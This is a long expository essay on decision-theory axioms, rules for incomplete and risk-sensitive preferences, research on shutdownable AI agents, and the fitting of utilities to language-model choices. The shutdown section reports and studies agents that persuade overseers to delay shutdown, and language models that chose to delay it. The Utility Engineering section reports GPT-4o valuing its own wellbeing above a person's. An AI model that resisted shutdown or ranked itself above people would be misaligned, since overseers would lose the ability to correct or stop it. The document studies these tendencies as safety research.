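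Gustafsson's case for completeness assumes that Thornley's policy of refusing A after giving up A+ is irrational. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, so having given up A+ is no reason to refuse A. On this view, the mistake must be the first trade, and the agent should have kept A+ instead of moving to a choice between A and B. From this he builds a money pump in which the agent's preferences compel every step towards the loss. Thornley answers that the coherence argument depends on a prediction that advanced AI systems will ignore their own history, not on whether rationality requires them to. A system that follows his policy does take its history into account.

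### What the policy costs

The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one commenter on Thornley's post asked whether that memory might be more useful for something else. Its choices also depend on its earlier ones. An agent that once gave up the egg with the dollar must choose the album over the plain egg, while an agent without that history may choose either.

The policy can also lead to bad choices after the outcome of a gamble is known. Suppose an agent turns down a sure $50 for a 90% chance of $200, loses, and is then offered $45. Because $45 is worse than the $50 it turned down, the policy requires the agent to refuse and end up with nothing. After a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

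Other commenters doubted that the agent's preferences would stay incomplete in any way that matters. As its list of rejected options grows, the policy determines more of its choices, and its preferences may look complete to someone who first observes it late. Thornley agrees that this would happen after a sufficiently wide variety of decisions, but replies that it might take a very long time or never happen. Under the policy, an agent that once took the egg over the album must afterwards act as if it preferred the egg to a slightly damaged album. But it can still have a preferential gap between the egg and the album with a dollar.

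A further exchange exposed a weakness in Thornley's assumptions. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle, so the pizza pump does not apply. But a trader could let the agent choose between X and Z and, if it took Z, charge it a cent to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X. The agent would end up with X but two cents poorer than if it had taken X at once. An agent that foresees these offers treats Z as "X minus two cents" and takes X. If X costs a cent at the start, it will pay that cent to avoid the later offers, even though it might have taken Z if no offers were coming. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, although the strategy isn't dominated. The two-cent pump also works on agents that don't foresee the trades, and Thornley said he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know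 in advance which trades they would be offered.

### Would an agent complete its own preferences?

John Wentworth once argued that markets and committees can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them.

In their example, two friends share a pizza. John gives anchovy a utility of 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. David gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. They swap pizzas only if both gain, so as a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Suppose that three times out of four they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, and otherwise they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy. David vetoes the first swap and John the second.

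Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of 1/3. They now get anchovy whenever they would have ended up with mushroom, and pepperoni a third of the time they would have ended up with anchovy. The chance of anchovy is still 75%, but the other 25% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected utility rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to fill them until a utility function describes their choices. They present this as an intuitive sketch and list problems with it, including that the friends ignore the future whenever they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

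In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the waste comes from the veto rule, under which an agent refuses every swap it does not strictly prefer, and that the post considers no other rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. An agent following this rule will keep an egg even when it could trade the egg for an album and then the album for an egg plus a dollar. It misses this sure gain because it never looks two trades ahead, and it can learn to look ahead without ranking the egg against the album.

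Thornley's policy is not enough here, because it only concerns options the agent has already turned down. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), proposes a rule that covers missed gains as well as losses. The agent compares whole plans, sets aside those that are unacceptable to it now, and avoids any remaining plan that was strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule by working backwards from the end of the decision never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof doesn't require the agent's preferences to be complete, or even transitive, as long as no cycle in them contains a strict preference.

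Petersen also takes up the worry that such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. A hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay, since it could just as well have set off for the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the worry then applies at the first step, when the agent settles on a plan. Someone who sees only the walk could predict the rest of it with a utility function that favours hay, but that function would be a poor guide to what the mule does if we put it back at the start.

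### Allais preferences in a decision tree

An agent can rank every pair of lotteries and still violate independence, as people do when they give the Allais answers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a variant in which the agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

A switch has two settings, A for the sure million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at A. Someone then tosses a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails the agent gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent may pay a cent to change the setting before the toss, and another cent to change it after tails.

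What the agent does depends on how it plans. A naive agent picks whichever plan looks best at each moment and assumes it will carry that plan out. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and chooses the best plan it will actually follow. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it.

| Agent | Before the toss | After tails | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pays to set B | pays to set A | tails: $1 million less 2 cents; heads: loses 1 cent |
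| Sophisticated | leaves A | leaves A | tails: $1 million; heads: nothing |
| Resolute | pays to set B | leaves B | 45% chance of $5 million, less 1 cent in every case |

The naive agent has followed a dominated strategy, because leaving the switch alone would have made it better off whichever way the toss went.

The sophisticated agent foresees that it would change the setting back after tails, so it keeps its cent. But it ends up with a lottery that it likes less than B, so it would pay someone to lock the switch at B before the toss. If it paid $100, it would get the 45% chance of $5 million that it could have had for a cent by setting the switch to B and leaving it there. Whether paying the $100 counts as a dominated strategy depends on whether a plan is available to an agent that knows it would abandon the plan.

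The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in 1990. A resolute agent gets the lottery it wanted and pays only once. After tails, however, it takes a 90% chance of $5 million over a sure $1 million, even though it would choose the sure $1 million if it met the same two options without any history. Petersen therefore describes resolute agents as sometimes choosing against their preferences.

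The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that there need not be a conflict, because an agent that violates independence can let its present preferences depend on the risks it has already run. In his example, a mother has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to either child outright, and asks for another. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

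Gustafsson assumes that only the options still within reach matter. This would rule out the mother's reasoning, just as it rules out Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences. The case for independence is strong if we grant this assumption, but without it an agent with Allais preferences can avoid the pump by remembering its plan. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not apply unmodified to an agent with preferential gaps.

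Even the pizza eater could protect itself with a policy of never completing a cycle. But it would then have to keep the onion slice while preferring mushroom, whereas the album's owner gives up nothing it prefers. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore has more reason to change them than an agent with gaps in its preferences.

### From avoiding losses to real systems

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) treats the coherence argument as a prediction about AI systems with roughly human abilities or better. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the case for completeness succeeds for this purpose, but he rejects the first premise because nobody has a money pump for continuity. An agent that won't accept any risk of a disaster, however small, will pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one. This may be a bad use of money, but it isn't a sure loss, since each payment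 removes some risk.

Bales also doubts the second premise. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle, even though competition ought to eliminate exploitable institutions. On a three-member board, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member has a consistent ranking. Boards presumably keep voting because nobody exploits the cycle, or because the advantages of voting outweigh the harm from being exploited. Many animals also appear to satisfy the axioms better than people do, which is some evidence that greater intelligence doesn't bring preferences closer to them.

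A weakness in an AI's preferences does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser would be open to fraud, threats and people who understand the stock market better than it does. Developers might therefore protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing every inconsistency from its preferences. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world.

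An AI that designs its own successor has another reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could build a successor with consistent preferences by making it prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. This is a judgement about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and he acknowledges that his examples of boards and animals are only suggestive. He thinks we can defend the weaker prediction that concern about exploitation will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. But we can infer little from this prediction about what an AI will do unless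 we also know something about its goals, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

AI Impacts likewise argues that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and that an AI would have to meet four conditions to respond to it unaided. The AI must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it has no clear view of its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention. The AI must also treat them as a reason to change, since an agent with cyclic preferences could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because it approved of each trade. Finally, it must be able to alter its preferences. Its developers could make the change for it, but they would mainly want an AI that shares their own preferences, and coherence might just be a by-product of that. The pressure may often be too weak to matter.

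Where pressure to become coherent does change an AI, AI Impacts expects the changes to be small. Suppose an AI is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start valuing the exact sequence of purchases it happened to make. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. If so, an AI's aims before it becomes coherent predict its later behaviour better than the axioms do.

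## Which rules remain if an axiom is given up?

An agent that breaks one of the four axioms can still choose by a definite rule. Economists and philosophers have developed several such rules, mostly to explain choices that people actually make. The table below lists the main ones, along with two formulas that engineers use to train cautious systems.

| Rule | Axiom relaxed | Extra parameters | Choice experiment that would reveal it |
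|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility | Independence | A risk function r | The Allais choices: change an outcome that both options share and see if the choice changes |
| Prospect theory | Independence, and the assumption that only final amounts matter | Loss aversion λ, weighting exponent δ, a reference point | Describe the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses |
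| Multi-utility preferences | Completeness | Several utility functions instead of one | Improve one of two options slightly and see if the agent still has no preference |
| Lexicographic utility | Continuity | A second utility, which only breaks ties in the first | Shrink the probability of a disaster and see if the agent ever accepts it for a gain |
| Maxmin expected utility | Independence, when probabilities are unknown | A set of probability functions | Ellsberg's urn |
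| Epstein–Zin preferences | None of the four for lotteries settled at a single date, but only final probabilities no longer matter | ρ, separate from γ | Offer the result of a lottery now or later, with the payment date fixed |
| Exponential certainty equivalent | None | θ | Add a sure amount to every outcome and see if the certainty equivalent rises by exactly that amount |
| Conditional value at risk | Independence | The share q of worst cases that counts | Improve only the outcomes outside the worst share and see if the choice changes |

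All these rules keep transitivity, at least for strict preferences. Prospect theory departs furthest from expected utility, because the description of an outcome can change its value. Epstein–Zin preferences drop the condition that only the final probabilities matter, so an agent may care when it learns the result of a lottery.

### Weighting outcomes by their rank

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains how to calculate expected utility from the bottom up. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to get at least that much. It then adds the increase in utility from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. For a lottery with a probability p of the better of two outcomes, this gives u(low) + p[u(high) − u(low)].

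Rank-dependent rules replace the probability p with a weight r(p), so the lottery is worth

u(low) + r(p)[u(high) − u(low)].

The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With more than two outcomes, ordered from worst to best, the value is

u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xᵢ)·[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum starts from the second-worst outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value, which makes the agent cautious.

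The economist John Quiggin published a rule of this type in 1982. Buchak's version, risk-weighted expected utility, also covers probabilities that come from the agent's own beliefs. She defends it as a standard of rational choice and treats utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk as three separate components of a decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two coffee drinkers to show why the separation matters. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. Risk-weighted utility can represent this difference because it allows every cup to have a utility of 1 for the second drinker. With r(p) = p², the toss is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to that drinker, which is less than the sure cup's utility of 1.

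With u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = 2, the same function fits the Allais choices. In decision one, the sure million is worth 1. The gamble has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, and the agent takes the sure million. In decision two, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent takes the riskier option. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the riskier option both times.

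The choice changes because the 1% chance that separates the safer option from the riskier one has a different weight in each decision. In decision one, this 1% is the difference between a certain $1 million and a 99% chance of at least $1 million, and its weight is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. In decision two, it only raises the chance of winning something from 10% to 11%, and its weight is 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. The chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million has a weight of 0.01 in both decisions, which is between those two weights.

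Risk-weighted utility still satisfies a restricted form of independence. Changing a shared outcome cannot alter the choice if all the options involved rank the states in the same order, from worst to best. If an agent reversed its choice in such a case, that would be evidence against the rule.

The shape of r also matters. The agent whose preference switched in the last section preferred a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No power of p fits these choices, because halving both probabilities would multiply both values by the same number. The function r(p) = p/(2 − p) fits them if u($5 million) = 1.2. The sure $1 million then has a value of 1 and the 90% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.982, while the 50% chance of $1 million has a value of 0.333 and the 45% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.348. This function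 and these utilities also fit the original Allais choices.

Rabin's result about small bets also does not apply to risk-weighted utility. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and has r(½) = 0.48. It refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 at any level of wealth, since −100 + 0.48 × 205 = −1.60. But it accepts an even bet to lose $2,000 or win $2,200. By Rabin's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser that refused the first bet at every level of wealth would also refuse the second.

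One objection is that an agent with such preferences may turn down free information. Suppose the agent with the switch gets nothing on heads and its chosen option on tails, and someone offers to reveal the toss before it chooses. If it saw tails, it would take the sure million, so accepting the offer gives it a 50% chance of $1 million, worth 0.333. If it chooses without looking, it can have a 45% chance of $5 million, worth 0.348. If it foresees this, it will refuse to look. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information of this kind.

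### Several utility functions at once

Aumann, who objected to completeness, showed in 1962 that if an agent cannot compare some options but satisfies the other axioms, there is a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent prefers A to B. But A may also have the higher expected utility when the agent cannot compare the two, so one such function is not enough to identify the gaps in its preferences.

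Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy all the standard axioms except completeness. The agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. If some functions give A the higher expected utility and others give B the higher, the agent cannot rank the two.

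Take the Fabergé egg and the wedding album from the last section, and add a watch. Suppose the set contains two functions:

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Egg with a dollar | 11 | 6 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |
| Watch | 7 | 7 |
| Even chance of egg or album | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Both functions give the egg with a dollar a higher value than the egg alone, but only one of them values either option above the album. The agent also has no preference between the watch and either the egg or the album. Yet it prefers a coin toss between the egg and the album over the watch, because the toss has a higher value than the watch under both functions.

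The set of utility functions doesn't determine what the agent will pick when its preferences have a gap. Aumann suggests that it may pick any option unless it prefers another available one. If the egg, album and watch are on offer, this rule permits all three. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it first, which excludes the watch. An experimenter who already knows the set and sees an agent take the watch therefore learns that the agent doesn't follow E-admissibility.

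In a forum comment, Thornley, writing as EJT, describes a pattern of trades that reveals a gap in an agent's preferences. The agent trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for an improved B. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would show that it was indifferent between A and B, and it would have to accept the third.

### Preferences designed for shutdown

Thornley studies incomplete preferences as a way to build useful AI agents that will not resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences can be neutral between an early and a late shutdown only when the two are exactly equally good. Any small improvement to what it could achieve by running longer would give it a reason to resist.

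*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until shutdown. The agent should have a gap between trajectories of different lengths, meaning that it prefers neither, however much either is improved. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that chooses at random between two trajectories prefers neither.

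Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of an early shutdown, and will finish 2 tasks if it stops early and 10 if it stops late. It could cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10% by persuading its overseer to wait, but the effort would reduce the tasks it finishes to 1 or 9. An agent that maximises the expected number of tasks will persuade the overseer, because this raises the expected number from 6 to 8.2. Thornley's agent gives the two lengths equal weight whatever their probabilities, so it compares 2 + 10 with 1 + 9 and does not persuade the overseer.

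To train this behaviour, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. In the later experiments of Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a program moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The reward for a coin is

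0.9^(a − n/k) × (value of the coin)/(highest total available at that length),

where n is the number of earlier rounds on the same grid, a is the number of those in which the agent chose its current length, and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of ten rounds. Taking the best coin now earns 0.73 on the long route and 1.37 on the short one. The agent cannot observe its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose between the lengths at random.

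A newer account of this work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In new tasks of the same type as those in training, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer trajectory fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. A harder test used 500 prompts in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every given trajectory length, so a model with the intended preferences would never delay. The average probability of delaying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, which the theory does not require.

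In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that the case for accepting it needs more evidence. In the grid experiments, Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained with the new reward did 11% or 18% better on new grids than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. But their measure of usefulness compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the route length it chose. If the short route leads to a coin worth 2 and the long route to a coin worth 4, an agent that picks between them at random collects 3 on average instead of 4, but still gets a perfect usefulness score.

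Giving up continuity is another way to keep an agent from trading safety for other goals. A lexicographic utility gives each outcome two numbers, and the second matters only when two options have the same expected value on the first. If the first number is 0 for a disaster and 1 otherwise, the agent will refuse any profit that raises the risk of disaster, even by one in a billion. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with utilities that violate continuity, and models shutdown as part of a game in which an AI assists a person. A strict priority is difficult to use in practice because almost every action changes the risk of disaster slightly, so the second number would hardly ever affect a choice.

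### When the probabilities are unknown

No single probability function fits the choices of the people who prefer to bet on red in Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, represent their beliefs with a set of probability functions instead. The agent calculates the expected utility of an act under every function in the set and values the act at the lowest result.

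The urn holds 30 red balls, and anything from 0 to 60 of the others may be black. With u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0, the four bets have these values:

| Winning colours | Lowest expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | The same in every case |
| Black | 0 | No black balls |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | No yellow balls |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | The same in every case |

The agent prefers red to black, but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as many people do.

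Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with an act whose result is the same in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. It might hold no red balls or no black balls, so the agent values a bet on either colour at 0. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is 50% whatever is in the urn. The agent therefore strictly prefers this mixture to either bet, although full independence would require indifference.

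The set does not have to contain every possible composition. If the agent is sure that Ellsberg's urn has at least 15 black and 15 yellow balls, a bet on black is worth 1/6 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, and it still makes the usual choices. An agent that considers every composition, but gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4, assigns exactly the same values. An observer therefore cannot tell from these four bets whether an agent has firmer beliefs or a more optimistic rule.

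Maxmin expected utility describes the Ellsberg choices, but an engineer can also use it as a design rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the set of priors can stand for the possible distributions in a statistical problem, and that their theorem then supports Wald's rule of preparing for the worst. A designer who doesn't know how often a robot will meet a wet floor could choose the policy whose worst expected result across the possible frequencies is highest.

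### Objectives that engineers impose

Rank-dependent utility, prospect theory and Epstein–Zin preferences began as models of human choice. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, engineers instead choose a formula because they want a system to be cautious. One such formula is the exponential certainty equivalent,

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)],

where X is the total return, E is the average over possible returns, and a larger θ makes the system more cautious. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average. For small θ it is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth about 38 when θ = 0.01, and about 7 when θ = 0.1.

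This objective satisfies all four axioms, because it is the certainty equivalent of an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = −exp(−θx). Adding 10 to every return raises the objective by 10, but multiplying every return by 10 does not scale it in proportion. With θ = 0.01, an even chance of 0 or 1,000 is worth about 69. An engineer who rescales the rewards without adjusting θ therefore changes the system's attitude to risk.

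The exponential has an advantage over subtracting a multiple of the variance, which can make the best action depend on earlier rewards. If a system has already received x and will receive y, then exp(−θ(x + y)) = exp(−θx) × exp(−θy). Past rewards multiply the term for every remaining option by the same factor, so without discounting they do not affect which option is best. If no reward is negative, this objective even fits the form that Bowling and colleagues derived for Markov rewards. With u = 1 − exp(−θ × return), a step with reward x followed by a history h has the utility

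[1 − exp(−θx)] + exp(−θx)·u(h).

The bracket acts as the reward for the step, and exp(−θx) as its discount factor.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst fraction q of cases. Suppose a policy returns 100 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR at q = 10% is 0. At q = 20% it is 50, because half of the worst 20% of cases return 0 and half return 100. At q = 100% it equals the ordinary average of 90.

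CVaR is a rank-dependent rule with u(x) = x. Its risk function r is 0 for probabilities up to 1 − q and then rises in a straight line to 1. CVaR violates independence. At q = 50%, a sure 40 is better than an even chance of 0 or 100, which has a CVaR of 0. But if a coin toss replaces each option with 0 half the time, both have a CVaR of 0, so neither is better. The best next action can also depend on earlier rewards, because they affect whether a run is likely to end up among the worst cases.

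A program that calculates one of these objectives for every available plan and picks the highest-scoring one has the attitude to risk its engineer chose. A network trained on the objective may not have that attitude, for the same reason that a network trained on a reward may not pursue that reward. With CVaR at q = 20%, the engineer can check by raising only the returns in the best 80% of cases, which do not affect CVaR at that level. If the network then switches to an option it had rejected, it is not choosing by CVaR.

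## Can a utility function be recovered from a language model's choices?

Nobody chose a formula for a language model's preferences, as an engineer does when training a network on conditional value at risk, so researchers have to work backwards from the model's answers. The answers also vary, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. A model asked to choose between a kayak and a coffee mug may say kayak the first time and mug the second. If every choice revealed a preference, the only utility function that fits both answers would give the kayak and the mug equal utility.

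### Utility plus noise

A random utility model allows for such variation. Each option has a fixed utility, but every time the agent chooses, it adds a new random error to each utility and takes the option with the higher total. The errors rarely change the result when the gap in utility is large, but the choice gets close to a coin toss as the gap shrinks.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If option A has an average utility of μ_A and its errors have a standard deviation of σ_A, then

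P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Economists often use the logit model instead, in which the errors follow a slightly lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. This gives a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−κ[u(A) − u(B)])).

The parameter κ is the agent's choice sensitivity. If u(A) = 0.9 and u(B) = 0.5, the agent picks A 69% of the time with κ = 2 and 98% of the time with κ = 10. With κ = 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models.

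An observer can use the logit formula to infer utility gaps from choice frequencies. If an agent picks A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so κ times the utility gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it also picks B over C 80% of the time, the gaps add and the odds multiply, so it should pick A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three frequencies under the formula.

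Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps between utilities with lotteries, whereas a random utility model measures them by how consistently the agent chooses one option over another. The two methods can disagree because an agent may choose very consistently even when little is at stake, as when nearly all raters prefer the version of a text with a typo corrected.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

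In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o. They wrote 500 outcomes as short statements. In some, the model receives a kayak, $10 or a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10%, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to some AIs.

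The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

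They then compared several measures of coherence with each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that they used as a measure of capability:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence of the model's choices | +0.80 |
| Probability of a cycle among three outcomes (log scale) | −0.79 |
| Prediction error of the fitted utilities | −0.77 |
| Mismatch between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | −0.91 |
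| The same mismatch when the model has to supply the probabilities | −0.77 |

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of the triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

Part of the trend may come from the question format. MMLU and the preference prompts both use multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, so a small model that cannot handle this format will look both ignorant and incoherent. The prediction error also falls if a model merely becomes more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues first measured this error by cross-entropy. For an agent that is truly indifferent between two options, cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, even if its utilities describe it perfectly. In a revised version a week later, they instead reported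 how accurately the fitted utilities predicted choices in a test set.

For the lottery test, the researchers treated lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" as additional outcomes. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of $100 and $0. They also used events with no stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win.

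This test matters because, without the noise, choices between sure outcomes determine only the order of those outcomes. The revised paper therefore describes the utilities as unique only up to changes that preserve the order. If the utility gaps inferred from noise also predict how a model ranks lotteries, they measure more than how consistently it chooses. The correlation of −0.91 shows that the mismatch shrinks as models become more capable, but not that it is small. Experiments on gambles with stated odds test the point more directly.

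Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the internal activity of open models. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. The larger network therefore contains information about the ranking, but a probe cannot show that the network uses it to choose.

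The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data causes this. More consistent answers would also make two models with the same underlying ranking look more alike. Most of the models tested also clustered together politically on 150 proposals for US policy, which fits earlier reports that language models lean left.

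### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely quotable results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. The researchers asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives in a given country, and fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a·ln N + c

to the utility of N units. They then calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

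These figures are hard to interpret because the same exchange rate can arise when the model strongly favours one country, or when it favours that country slightly and its choices depend little on the number of lives. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(difference in c ÷ a), so a rate of 10 means only that the difference in c is 2.3 times a.

Suppose the combined noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1. A model with an exchange rate of 10 would then choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time if a = 1, but only 59% of the time if a = 0.1. Most people would judge these two models very differently, even though their exchange rates are the same.

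If the curves have different values of a, the rate also depends on the amounts and can become absurd. One rate for the wellbeing of named people is 6.4 × 10²¹. The unit is a quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health), and the plotted utilities cover 0.1 to 10 such years, so a rate that large must come from extending a fitted curve far beyond that range.

### Which question did the model answer?

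The prompt presents the two options as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" This could be a choice between two acts, such as saving people in one country or in another, or between two pieces of news. News that doctors saved ten people in Nigeria might suggest that hospitals there are improving, while the same news from the United States might suggest very little. A model could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing an American life less.

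Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright, and they treat the exchange rates as values hidden by such a denial. But if the model took the prompts to be about news, it was answering a different question, and its denial does not conflict with the exchange rates.

Many of the outcome descriptions also use "you" to refer to the model. A language model cannot paddle a kayak, so to make sense of an offer of one, it has to answer as somebody who can. The fitted utilities may then describe that imagined person.

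The forced choice between two letters is another difficulty. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that some forced choice is necessary, because a model that never has to trade honesty against helpfulness doesn't show which matters more to it. But it warns that offering only two answers makes the results sensitive to framing and unlikely to generalise. It cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models that could answer more freely shifted from "protective" to "personal" values. Its remedy is to keep the conflict between values but offer more than two answers.

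*Utility Engineering* responds with robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers translated the prompts into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with others, and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. In each case the resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals, while random utilities did not.

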